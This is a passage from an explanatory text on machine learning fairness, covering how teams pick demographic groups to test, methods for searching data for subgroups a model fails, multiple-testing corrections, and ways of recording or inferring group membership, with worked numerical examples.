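These reasons can conflict. One participant mentioned British English as a case the team could address quickly. Madaio and colleagues object that British English speakers are unlikely to experience especially bad performance and are not typically marginalised. Another member of the team, thinking about publicity and harm, ranked speakers of African-American language higher. In this case, concern about the company's image favoured the group with the stronger claim to protection, but it does little to help people whose complaints never spread.

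Customers had more influence than other affected people partly because teams already talked to them. Teams normally involved customers and users, often only for feedback on something already built, and many had no process for reaching anyone else. Commercial pressure reinforced this habit. On the fraud detection project, one side wanted a strict model and the business side wanted a more flexible one. The team brought the two sides together, but nobody in those discussions represented the people whose transfers the system might wrongly stop. One member said the team eventually "gave in to the commercial point of view".

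Companies also pushed teams to launch quickly in new countries, leaving little time to find local experts. Teams relied on their own members' experience and considered collecting test data from fellow employees, although participants recognised that those employees write and talk like the people building the system. Many companies ranked markets in tiers, often starting with North American English. One manager worried that if a productivity feature reached a third-tier language two years late, the gap in opportunity between markets would keep widening.

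Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) found a similar pattern in a more recent survey, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, which asked 130 AI practitioners about a specific system they had worked on. Of these, 58% had involved typical end users, but only 11% had involved affected people who don't use the system. Yet 32% said such people existed, so at least about two-thirds of the systems known to affect non-users were built without involving them. For the general public, the figures were 4% and 28%. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. Most respondents came from a paid survey platform, so the exact percentages may not hold across the industry, but the differences are large.

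When teams do consult outsiders, they often do it too late to change the list of groups. The most common methods in the survey were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which usually come after a team has decided what the system is for. Time pressure contributes. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners across 23 countries and found that teams frequently put model performance, deadlines and missing features ahead of fairness.

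Regulation can make testing for discrimination routine without adding to the groups tested. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people about discrimination testing in US lending. Every participant who worked at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team designated for this testing. But one engineer said that firms mostly tested credit models for disparate impact by race and sex because they believed this satisfied regulators, although the law covers other attributes too. This is a single account, but other participants said that regulators' examinations influenced their work more than the risk of lawsuits did. That influence may now weaken because, since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

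### Health care: naming groups in advance

Health care has a more developed procedure for choosing groups, which comes from the international programme STANDING Together. The programme's 29 recommendations on health data appear in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024).

Under the recommendations, developers should identify "contextualised groups of interest" in advance. Members of each group share attributes that are known or suspected to be linked to unequal health outcomes, and the link must relate to the system's intended use. Developers can find these groups through published research, experts, people with relevant lived experience, and data analysis. They should then include the groups in their data where possible, disclose which are missing, and report each group's performance with its uncertainty. After that,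 they should look for performance gaps in groups they had not identified.

STANDING Together has no fixed list of attributes. It started with funding to address bias related to race and ethnicity, but Alderman and colleagues came to see the relevant attributes as wide-ranging, overlapping and dependent on context. Caste, for example, affects health in some countries and not in others. The recommendations therefore distinguish attributes that put people at risk almost everywhere, such as extreme old age, severe disability or being a refugee, from those that do so only in particular places, such as belonging to a marginalised local religion.

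Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, suggest applying the recommendations to a tool that detects when a pregnant woman's condition is getting worse. Such a tool might rely partly on pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Alderman and colleagues note that these devices overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin, so the tool could miss an emergency in a woman with darker skin even if the training data included many women like her. Women who can't afford to travel to appointments are at risk for a different reason. Their records may be incomplete, which a better oximeter would not fix.

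The programme used the Delphi method, in which participants vote on proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise the proposals in response to comments. A literature review and a survey of experts led to 30 draft items. The first online round had 194 voters and the second had 106. In a third round, 71 people considered one late addition. Dropping an item required at least 75% of voters to favour excluding it, and no item reached that threshold.

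The final two-day meeting, in Birmingham, England, in June 2023, had a stricter rule. An item needed at least 70% of the votes to stay in, and a vote didn't count if 10% or more of participants abstained. The 26 participants considered the 31 existing items and one new one, and removed three. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the project, but only this meeting removed any items. Seven of its participants already belonged to the programme's working group or patient committee.

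A consensus process can show that informed people find a procedure reasonable, but not that following it leads to better systems. Laws and Cockburn report that medical device regulators in the UK and Australia have acknowledged the STANDING Together recommendations, but that adoption needs more work and developers lack tools for applying them. STANDING Together asks developers to document any method they use to change performance across groups, but it doesn't endorse these methods, including fairness training, because research into their validity is still under way.

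### General-purpose chatbots

A medical device normally has a stated intended use, which is a starting point for forecasting who will use it or be affected by it, but a general-purpose chatbot doesn't. The same model might help a tenant write a complaint and an employer screen applicants, and its developer can't list all the people involved in such uses.

The developer can still test for two ways a chatbot may fail a group. It may give people worse answers because of how they write or speak, such as in a regional dialect or a second language. It may also give answers that stereotype a group, whoever is asking. A test for one problem can easily miss the other. BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, tests for the second problem. It covers nine social dimensions, chosen as relevant to English-speaking settings in the United States. A developer that relies on BBQ adopts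 that choice of groups, even if its users are in Lagos or Jakarta.

Small average gaps on a test such as BBQ can also hide differences between groups. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates six models on BBQ for accuracy, patterns in their wrong answers, and consistency over repeated runs. Gaps between groups were sometimes small, but outcomes could still be uneven across groups defined by more than one attribute.

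One participant in Madaio and colleagues' workshops wanted linguists and researchers to draw up a company-wide list of groups. Every product team would have to consider the whole list, then set its own priorities. This would suit chatbots fairly well. The developer could test a broad list, while a business that builds the chatbot into a hiring tool or a health line could predict who will use it, since it knows its users much better than the developer does. But that business may be unable to retrain the model, so it needs a way to tell the developer about the gaps it finds.

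### Worked example: a speech recogniser in a new country

Suppose a company launches its speech recogniser in a country with one national language and several regional accents. A minority grew up speaking another language, which the state once banned from schools. The company expects people to use the recogniser in three settings.

- **Phone dictation.** People dictate messages and correct the mistakes themselves.
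- **A health line.** Callers book appointments by speaking to an automated system, and a misheard request can cost them the appointment.
- **Police interviews.** Officers use the recogniser to transcribe statements. The person they interview doesn't operate it and may never see the transcript.

The company has good reason to expect error rates to differ between accents. Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which five commercial speech recognisers had much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers. The speakers said the same words, so the researchers could be fairly sure that the gap came from how the systems processed the sound of speech, not from vocabulary. The gap may be a different size in another country, so the company has to start with estimates.

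It ranks groups by this rule:

priority score = likelihood of worse errors × severity of harm × number of people

Likelihood runs from 0 to 1. Severity runs from 1 (a word has to be retyped) to 10 (lasting harm). The number of people is in thousands, and all the figures are invented.

| Group and setting | Likelihood | Severity | People (thousands) | Priority score | Risk per person (likelihood × severity) |
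|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional accents, dictation | 0.3 | 2 | 800 | 480 | 0.6 |
| People over 70, health line | 0.5 | 5 | 150 | 375 | 2.5 |
| City speakers who mix in English, dictation | 0.6 | 1 | 500 | 300 | 0.6 |
| Minority-language speakers, police interviews | 0.8 | 8 | 30 | 192 | 6.4 |
| People with speech impairments, health line | 0.9 | 5 | 20 | 90 | 4.5 |

The rule ranks minority-language speakers fourth, as would a ranking by group size alone. A ranking by history would put them first, because the state suppressed their language and a false police statement could add to that injustice.

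Group size influences the result more than severity does. The largest group is 40 times the size of the smallest, while the highest severity is only eight times the lowest and the highest likelihood only three times. Minority-language speakers would need a severity of 20, on a scale that stops at 10, to score as high as people with regional accents. On the same scale, a false statement in a police file is only four times as bad as a nuisance in dictation, which few people would accept. Madaio and colleagues warn that this type of calculation can favour larger groups over smaller, more marginalised ones.

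Leaving out the number of people gives the risk per person, which puts minority-language speakers first and people with speech impairments second. But this ranking could put a group of 50 people ahead of a group of a million. If the company can afford to study four groups, taking the top two from each ranking is a reasonable compromise. That selects people with regional accents, people over 70, minority-language speakers and people with speech impairments. It leaves out city speakers who mix in English, the second-largest group, because the errors they face are frequent but easy to correct. The sales department might object, since these speakers could be some of the company's best customers.

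The choice also affects how the company collects data. If it recruited 1,500 speakers from the five groups in proportion to their size, only 30 would be minority-language speakers and 20 would have speech impairments. To learn much about these two groups, which have the highest risk per person, it would have to recruit far more than their proportional share.

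## Searching the data for groups the model fails

A model may fail groups of people that the team didn't think to list. Once the model has made predictions on labelled examples, software can search those examples for sets with unusually many errors. These sets are often called error slices.

A classifier can seem fair when race and sex are checked separately and still fail people with a particular combination of the two. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population split evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that selects only Black men and white women.

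| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A team that checked race and sex separately would find no gap, and a fairness objective that covered only those two attributes would have nothing to correct.

### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

When the data record attributes such as age and sex, the search is mostly counting.

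1. Measure the error rate of every group that a single attribute defines, such as women or people over 60.
2. Split those groups by a second attribute, then by a third.
3. Drop any combination with too few examples. Adding another attribute can only shrink it, so the search can skip all its subdivisions too.
4. Rank the remaining groups by how far their error rate exceeds the overall rate.

Dropping small groups early saves a lot of work. Four attributes with five values each make 1,295 possible groups, because a group can fix each attribute at one value or ignore it. Slice Finder, the tool in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), can search such combinations, or search less exhaustively by training a decision tree to find where the model makes mistakes. According to *VISLIX* (2025), later tools such as DivExplorer and SliceLine use frequent itemset mining, a family of algorithms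 for finding combinations that occur often.

A search can find failures that a check by race alone would miss. Lin, Gupta and Jagadish (*Mitigating Subgroup Unfairness in Machine Learning Classifiers*, 2024) trained a decision tree to predict reoffending from ProPublica's COMPAS data. Its false positive rate was 27.6% overall and 36.9% for Black defendants, a gap that would pass a ten-point limit. But the rate was 100% for Black defendants aged 25 to 45 with more than three previous offences.

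This kind of search can use only recorded attributes. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that the data may lack the right categories, and photographs and free text often have no categories at all. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends the approach to images by constructing hypotheses about where a model fails, for example on partly hidden pedestrians. It scores how strongly each object fits a hypothesis, then tests whether errors rise with the score.

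### Finding risky regions before training

A team can also search the training data before it has a model. Lin and colleagues look for groups whose ratio of positive to negative examples differs sharply from that of neighbouring groups, which differ from them in one attribute value. They expect a classifier to favour the majority label in such a group, so too many positives should produce false positives.

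In the COMPAS data, 882 defendants aged 25 to 45 with more than three previous offences had reoffended and 397 had not, a ratio of 2.22, compared with 0.64 among their neighbours in the data. The decision tree's false positive rate for this group was 96.5%. To lower the ratio to 0.64, Lin and colleagues would remove 384 borderline positive examples and duplicate 384 borderline negative ones.

They tested this remedy by predicting income from 45,222 census records, with groups defined by race and sex. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between a group and the whole population, multiplied by the group's size.

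| Method | Unfairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0210 | 81.3% |
| Rebalancing skewed groups | 0.0055 | 79.3% |
| Reweighting examples so that every group has the same ratio | 0 | 80.2% |
| Adding examples of under-represented groups | 0.0218 | 81.5% |

Simple reweighting did better here on both measures, though Lin and colleagues report that their method does better with more attributes. Adding examples of scarce groups did not reduce unfairness, so a group's size alone may not explain its errors.

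A skewed ratio can reflect a real difference between groups rather than bad data. People with many previous offences may reoffend more often, for example, and rebalancing would then teach the model something false about them. Deciding which explanation is right requires knowing how the data arose. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) addresses the related problem of estimating how unfair the population behind the training data is, and how uncertain that estimate is, without auditing any particular model.

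### Clustering the mistakes

For images and text, a search can use a neural network's numerical representation of each input. Similar inputs have similar representations, so mistakes with something in common tend to lie close together. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a search tool that works in three steps.

1. It represents every input in a space shared by images and text, so that a photograph lies near phrases that describe it.
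2. It clusters the inputs by their position, their true label and the model's prediction, which separates regions where the model makes the same kind of mistake.
3. It describes each cluster with the phrases that lie nearest to it.

Some models, for example, learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays from the chest drains used to treat them, and so missed patients who had not yet received a drain. Hospital records may not include who has a drain, so a search of recorded attributes could miss this group.

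Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how often such tools succeed, using 1,235 tests with known failing groups. Their tool, Domino, missed the group in most tests, but its 36% success rate was a large improvement over earlier methods, which reached at most 23%. Domino also gave the group's exact name in 35% of the tests.

A stronger successor, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), bases its descriptions on the concepts the model uses to make its predictions. It works with models that first predict concepts, such as "dark skin", and then predict the label from those concepts. The tool finds the concepts that most influence the wrong predictions, clusters the mistakes by them, and names each cluster after them. In a test on bird photographs where the background misleads the model, an average of 83% of the ten most typical examples in each matching cluster belonged to the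 known failing group, against 62% for Domino. When the researchers trained the model's two stages separately, the gap narrowed, with 78% for CB-SLICE and 72% for Domino.

The method requires somebody to label the concepts. The bird data came with labels for 112 features of the birds' bodies, but a team without group labels may not have concept labels either.

Descriptions can also be wrong. Konforti and colleagues report that for one group of misclassified women's faces, Domino gave the explanation "man" and another tool gave "native". Even an accurate description can mislead, as *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns, because a model that fails on a cluster often does no worse than average across all the examples that fit the cluster's description. Suppose a cluster holds 30 mistakes, all on comments that mention wheelchairs. If the data contain 300 such comments and the model gets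 the other 270 right, its error rate on all 300 is 10%, which may be no worse than average. A team should therefore collect every example that fits the description and measure the model's error rate on the full set.

Annotators can help collect the examples that belong to a group. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had software choose which comments an annotator should label, usually those it was least sure of. After 250 labels out of a possible 12,504, the software could tell whether a comment belonged to one group with 85.8% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the group's size, since always answering "no" would score 80% if the group made up a fifth of the comments. Groups based on identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn than groups based on readers' reactions, probably because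 comments about the same identity share more vocabulary.

### Training a second model as an auditor

Kearns and colleagues train a second model, the auditor, to find a group that the first model treats differently, rather than checking groups one by one. Their procedure for false positive rates is as follows.

1. The first model, the learner, trains in the ordinary way.
2. The auditor sees only the protected attributes of the truly negative examples, and tries to predict which ones the learner marks positive. If it succeeds, its prediction rule defines a group with an unusual false positive rate.
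3. The learner adds a penalty for that group to its loss and trains again.
4. The two repeat this for thousands of rounds, and the final classifier picks at random among the learner's versions.

The auditor must use simple rules to define groups. Any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies, but that set is known only afterwards, and penalizing the model for it would fit the noise in one sample. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst group is computationally hard in general, even with simple rules. They use fast approximate methods, so the model may still be unfair to some group even if the auditor finds none.

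Kearns and colleagues used data on 1,994 US communities to predict which were in the top 30% for violent crime. The auditor could combine 18 attributes, mostly racial. The learner's results ranged from 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025 to 21% error with no measured unfairness. Always predicting "low crime" would give 30% error. They measured these results on the same communities they trained on, but Lin and colleagues later ran the method on the census data and tested it on separate records. Unfairness fell from 0.0210 to 0.0032, and accuracy from 81.3% to 78.9%. Training took about ten minutes, compared with one second for reweighting.

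The unfairness score gives less weight to small groups. It multiplies the gap in false positive rates by the share of all examples that are both in the group and truly negative. A score of 0.025 could mean a 10-point gap for a quarter of the data or a 50-point gap for one-twentieth of it. The score can therefore be low even when the model treats a few people very badly.

### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) develops a related idea for models that predict probabilities. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that 70% of the applicants with a score of 0.7 repay their loans. A model can be calibrated overall and still be unfair. For example, a lender could score everyone in a poor district at the district's average repayment rate. The scores would be correct on average but would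 penalise every reliable borrower there.

Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be right within every group that a chosen type of rule can define. For each such group S and each score v,

|v − share of people in S with score v who have the outcome| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. Suppose 1,000 applicants have a score of 0.7 and 700 of them repay. Among the 100 who are self-employed tenants, 90 repay, so their score is too low by 0.2. The algorithm raises it to 0.9. That leaves 900 applicants with a score of 0.7, of whom 610, or 68%, repay. Each correction can disturb other groups, so the algorithm keeps checking until none is off by more than α. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this correction need not make the predictions less accurate.

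Multicalibration does not equalise error rates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.8 chance of rain every day in one city and 0.2 in another, and over ten days it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if a score above 0.5 counts as predicting rain, the false positive rate is 100% in the first city and zero in the second. A team that wants equal false positive rates needs a different objective. Multicalibration also treats the labels as correct, so it can't fix labels that record biased decisions.

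The original algorithm needs a list of groups, which partly defeats the purpose of searching for them. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a version developed at Meta that needs only the features to protect, such as age and country. It gives these features and the model's current predictions to a set of decision trees, which learn where the predictions are off. It then corrects the predictions and repeats the process until the corrections no longer help on held-out data.

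Across 11 data sets, MCGrad cut multicalibration error over a very large set of groups by an average of 56.1%. The 2017 algorithm cut it by 1.4%, but it was given fewer than 15 groups to work with. On those groups the gap was much smaller, with MCGrad cutting the error by 54% and the 2017 algorithm by 36%. Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, and in live tests it beat a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models. Those tests measured overall predictive performance, so they show that the method is practical at scale but provide little evidence about its effect on any group.

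### Giving hard examples more weight

A team can also skip naming groups and give more weight to the examples the model does poorly on. In the simplest version, the team trains a model, marks the training examples the model gets wrong, and trains a second model that counts each marked example several times.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples come from a group nobody recorded. The first model gets 30 of them wrong, along with 70 of the other 950. Counting each misclassified example five times raises the group's share of the total weight from 5% to 12%. But if 40 of the other 70 are labelling errors, those 40 examples get 14% of the weight, more than the whole group. The method works best where labels are reliable, and labels may be least reliable for marginalised groups.

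Clusters can replace the missing group labels. *AIA²* (2026) groups training texts by meaning and by how the model performs on them, updates the groups as training proceeds, and uses them to decide where to add examples. The result depends on how well the clusters match real groups. When Konforti and colleagues tested an older clustering tool called GEORGE, its score for recovering known failing groups was 0.84 on photographs of cats and dogs but only 0.18 on the birds. With either approach, the team still needs group labels on some test examples to check whether a particular group benefited.

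### The cost of searching

If the model has no real gaps, a team that tests 200 groups at the 5% level should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms. This average holds even when the groups overlap, but the false alarms then tend to come in clusters of similar groups, which can make them look more convincing.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 groups, each group's p-value must be at or below 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% or less. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of acceptable comments overall, and one group has 400 acceptable comments. At the ordinary level, an observed rate above about 7.1% would count as a gap. After the correction, the rate must exceed about 9%, so the test has less statistical power. The team has to divide by the number of groups it examined, including those it never reported.

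The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The team ranks the groups from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if no real gap exists. To keep the expected share of false alarms to 10% when testing 200 groups, the team finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most (k/200) × 0.10, and flags the first k groups. For example, it flags at least ten groups if the tenth p-value is at most 0.005, which is 20 times the Bonferroni limit.

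In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use the looser standard to flag groups because they consider a false alarm less harmful than wrongly declaring a model fair. To declare a model fair, they compute bounds on every group's gap that all hold at once. Their method resamples the test data with replacement hundreds of times. Each time, it recalculates every group's gap and records the largest deviation from the original estimates, after adjusting for group size. The 95th percentile of those deviations sets the margin of error for every group. Because overlapping groups tend to deviate together, this method usually has more statistical power than a Bonferroni correction.

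With 95% confidence, no group's true gap lies outside its bound, so a team can look at all the results, pick the worst group and still trust the bound. The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time did so in 84% of trials with 100 examples and 88% with 1,600. (Very small groups need other tests, such as the Bayesian ones in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.)

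Cherian and Candès also searched the COMPAS data on 6,781 people for combinations of race, sex and age with false positive rates at least five percentage points above average. They flagged nearly every group under 25, which suggests that a problem best known for affecting Black defendants affects young defendants generally. Which groups a search flags depends heavily on the error it counts. When Cherian and Candès looked instead at how often people marked high-risk reoffended, they flagged only women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

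Clustering tools and auditors consider so many possible groups that a team may not know what number to divide its significance threshold by. It can avoid this problem by splitting its test data, searching one part for groups and testing those groups on the other. If the search finds ten groups, the team divides only by ten, so each group needs a p-value below 0.05/10 = 0.005 on the second part. The second part also gives a less inflated estimate of each gap's size, since a search tends to pick groups whose errors happened to be high in the data it used. However, splitting leaves fewer examples of every group in each part.

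### Searched groups and listed groups

A search can find failures that no history, statute or forecast would suggest, such as errors on patients without chest drains. It can also find groups with no social meaning. In a test on handwritten digits, Konforti and colleagues found that their model misread some 3s as 2s when they appeared on the right. An engineer can fix that, but when a search of data about people produces an equally arbitrary group, the team can't consult the group's members or easily judge whether they are already worse off.

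A search can't reveal mistakes that are also in the labels, as with the managers who underrated women. It also can't find people who are absent from the data. People who can't afford to travel to a clinic, for example, may be missing from its records, and only someone who already knows about them can collect their data. A search will also usually drop a group with only a few examples. Lin and colleagues, for instance, ignore groups of 30 or fewer.

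Listed groups also need less statistical correction, because there are fewer of them. A team with ten listed groups and 200 searched ones could split its 5% allowance for false alarms into 4% for the list and 1% for the search. To be flagged, a listed group would then need a p-value of at most 0.004 and a searched group one of at most 0.00005, so the search would only slightly reduce the team's power to detect failures in the groups it already had reason to worry about.

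## Recording who belongs to each group

To measure a group's error rate, or to penalise a gap between groups during training, a team needs to know which examples belong to each group. Many data sets don't include this information. A lender's files may leave out applicants' race, and a comment rarely comes with its author's age or health. A team can ask people which groups they belong to, look them up in official records, have annotators judge membership, or infer it from a proxy such as a surname or an address. Each method leads to different errors, so the measured gap for the same model can vary with the method used.

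### Where labels come from

| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | An optional form for job applicants | Many people don't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest |
| Official records | A benefits agency's list of disabled claimants | The official definition may not fit the group |
| Annotators | Three people judge each photograph | They record how someone looks to them |
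| Inference from a proxy | Surname and address used to estimate race | Accuracy is often worst for minorities |

*Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) reports that experts strongly recommend asking people to report their own demographics, because other methods more often contradict how people see themselves. US employers and mortgage lenders must invite every applicant to answer demographic questions, but applicants can decline, and response rates to voluntary questions tend to be low. Some communities decline or misreport more than others, probably because earlier data collection harmed them.

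Payment can raise response rates, but it can also cause resentment. A data contractor offered Māori speakers $45 an hour to record their language for an AI tool. Advocates of Māori control over Māori data saw this as a new form of colonisation, and wanted to build their own tools or at least be full partners in the work.

The categories on a form also limit what a team can measure later. LinkedIn's voluntary survey lets people describe themselves in their own words, but the company may then file "Korean" under "East Asian". A team that keeps the original answers can still merge groups that turn out to be too small, but it can't split a broad category if that is all it kept.

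Using official records spares people another questionnaire, but agencies collect them for their own purposes. For example, legal and administrative definitions of disability are often much narrower than the way people describe themselves. A team that relies on benefits records will learn how its model treats people who qualified for benefits, but will miss many other disabled people.

Annotators' labels can differ from how people identify themselves. Bogen cites health care research in which observers' records were wrong up to 66% of the time when compared with self-reports. Perceived identity is sometimes the right thing to record, though. A host who turns away a guest because of race is acting on the race he perceives, so when Airbnb looked for racial gaps in how often hosts accepted guests, it had an outside partner record the perceived race of some users. California similarly requires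 police to record the perceived race of the people they stop.

Sexual orientation, gender identity and many disabilities are not visible. Guessing them can expose someone to stigma or danger even when the guess is wrong, so self-report is usually the only acceptable source.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

US law prohibits lenders from collecting race data for most consumer credit, so lenders that want to test their models have to estimate it. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two sets of census figures:

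P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname are white and 30% are Black. An applicant with that surname lives in a district that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white people and 4 in 10,000 of its Black people. Multiplying each surname share by the matching district figure gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Black, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2/(0.7 + 1.2), or 63%. This calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

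The team then has to decide how to use the probabilities. Bogen gives the example of a surname and postcode that yield 73% white, 22% Black, 4% Asian or Pacific Islander and 1% Hispanic. Meta, which has used BISG to test its own systems, assigned people to a category if the probability for that category exceeded 50%. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used the probabilities directly. Meta's rule would count all of 100 people with this surname and postcode as white, although about 22 are probably Black. Adding up the probabilities would include those 22 in the total for Black people, but wouldn't show which people they are.

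A team can also report results by a proxy, such as where people live, without guessing which group each person belongs to. If a model rejects more applicants from majority-Black districts, the team can report that, but it can't conclude that the model rejects more Black applicants, because the people rejected in those districts might be mostly white. Researchers at Twitter took this approach when they studied racial bias in the site's timeline, reporting results by the racial make-up of counties. Reporting by proxy protects privacy better than guessing each person's group, but it will miss harm to Black people who live in mostly white places.

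### Social categories and observable traits

A team labeling photographs can record a social category, such as race or gender, or an observable trait, such as skin tone or hairstyle. The conclusions the team can draw depend on which type of label it uses.

| Label | What a gap shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Race, as people report it | People who identify with the group get more errors | Whether skin tone, hairstyle, lighting or something else is the cause |
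| Race, as annotators perceive it | People who look to others like members get more errors | Whether the same holds for everyone who identifies with the group |
| Skin tone | The system does worse on darker skin | How the errors fall across racial groups |

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru grouped people by skin type rather than race in a well-known test of facial analysis software, which used photographs of parliamentarians from several countries. As Bogen recounts, they argued that appearance varies widely within a racial group and that racial categories differ between countries and change over time. Skin tone was also closely related to a likely cause of errors, because manufacturers had long calibrated cameras in relation to it.

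Even observable traits can be hard to label. For *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025), three non-experts sorted face images using the Fitzpatrick scale. Dermatologists use this scale to divide skin into six types by how it reacts to the sun, which a photograph doesn't show. The labelers so rarely agreed on types III and IV that the researchers merged the two.

A program can instead calculate skin tone from the colours in the image. Lafargue and colleagues use the individual typology angle (ITA):

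ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

L\* is lightness, from 0 to 100, and b\* measures how yellow or blue the colour is. Skin with L\* = 70 and b\* = 20 has an angle of 45°, and lower angles mean darker skin. But if a dimmer photograph of the same face lowers L\* to 60, the angle falls to about 27°. The formula removes disagreement between annotators, but lighting can change the result even when the skin is the same. Lafargue and colleagues also found that a single angle could correspond to several Fitzpatrick types.

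Whether race or skin tone is the better label depends on what the team will do with the result. An engineer adjusting a camera needs labels for skin tone, and a penalty on gaps between racial groups may not lead to the right repair. An employer worried about discrimination law needs labels for race, because the statutes list race. If errors come from hairstyle, a fairness objective that covers only skin tone could leave those errors uncorrected.

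### Comments about a group and comments by its members

A text classifier can fail a group by mishandling comments about it or comments that its members write. These are different sets and need different labels. Software can use a list of words to find most comments that mention a disability, but finding comments by disabled people requires information about who wrote them.

The earlier example of a comment classifier shows how much the results can differ. Suppose disabled people wrote 200 of the 880 acceptable comments, including 40 of the 80 that mention a disability, and the classifier reacts only to whether a comment mentions a disability.

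| Acceptable comments | Number | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a disability | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| No mention | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| By disabled authors | 200 | 18 | 9% |
| By other authors | 680 | 42 | 6.2% |

The gap in wrongful flag rates is 20 points when text is grouped by whether it mentions disability, but only about 3 points when it is grouped by whether the author is disabled, because disabled people mostly write about other things. A team that grouped text only by author might think the problem is minor, even though a disabled person who writes about disability still faces a one-in-four chance of being wrongly flagged.

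Conversely, if a classifier penalises a dialect, its speakers will have more of their comments flagged whatever the subject, and testing the classifier on comments that mention those speakers may not reveal this. Missed threats are a separate issue because they often harm the target rather than the author.

Labels for content are usually easier to obtain and raise fewer privacy concerns. Bogen suggests, for example, testing a résumé scanner with invented names that are common in different communities before any real applicant uses it. Such a test can show that the scanner reacts to names, but not how often real applicants from each community lose out, because their résumés also differ in other ways.

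### How wrong labels change a measured gap

Random mistakes in group labels make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of group A's acceptable comments and 20% of group B's, and the test data contain 1,000 such comments from each group. If 15% of the labels in each group are swapped at random, the measured rates become 11.5% and 18.5%, so the measured gap is 7 percentage points instead of 10.

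| Recorded group | Truly A | Truly B | Wrongly flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 850 | 150 | 85 + 30 = 115 | 11.5% |
| B | 150 | 850 | 15 + 170 = 185 | 18.5% |

The true gap is 10 points, but the measured gap is 7. Each recorded group now contains some of the other, which pulls the two rates together. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − α − β)

where α is the share of examples recorded as A that truly belong to B, and β is the share recorded as B that truly belong to A. Both are 0.15 here, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.7.

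*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) applies the same factor to training. A developer who wants to keep the true gap under 5 points should train with a limit of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points on the measured gap. The developer first has to estimate α and β, and noisier labels require more examples for the result to hold on new data.

Errors in recording group membership distort the results for small groups more than for large ones. If A has 900 comments and B has 100, swapping 15% of the group labels moves 135 of A's comments into B, where only 85 true members remain. B's measured rate falls from 20% to 13.9%, and the measured gap between the groups falls from 10 points to 3.7, which might not seem worth correcting.

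This formula works only if the mislabelled people are typical of their group. Inferred labels often don't meet that condition, because the proxy may be related to the outcome. Suppose a lender refuses 100 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants, a gap of 10 percentage points. The lender uses software that infers race partly from address, and it mislabels 200 Black applicants in mostly white districts as white.

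- If those 200 earn more than other Black applicants and the lender refuses only 5% of them, the recorded refusal rates are 9.2% for white applicants and 23.8% for Black applicants. The gap grows to almost 15 points.
- If they have recently taken on large mortgages and the lender refuses 40% of them, both recorded rates are 15% and the gap disappears.

Bogen likewise reports that imperfect inference can make disparities look smaller or larger than they are. A team can check for this by asking a sample of people to report their own race and comparing their answers with the inferred labels. Meta used a paid panel to validate BISG in this way. The team should also check whether the model treats mislabelled people differently from others in their group, since the share of wrong labels alone isn't enough to determine whether the measured gap is too small or too large.

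Lafargue and colleagues use a statistical test to judge whether an image collection under-represents a group, and they build the labelling model's known error rate into the test.

### What missing labels can hide

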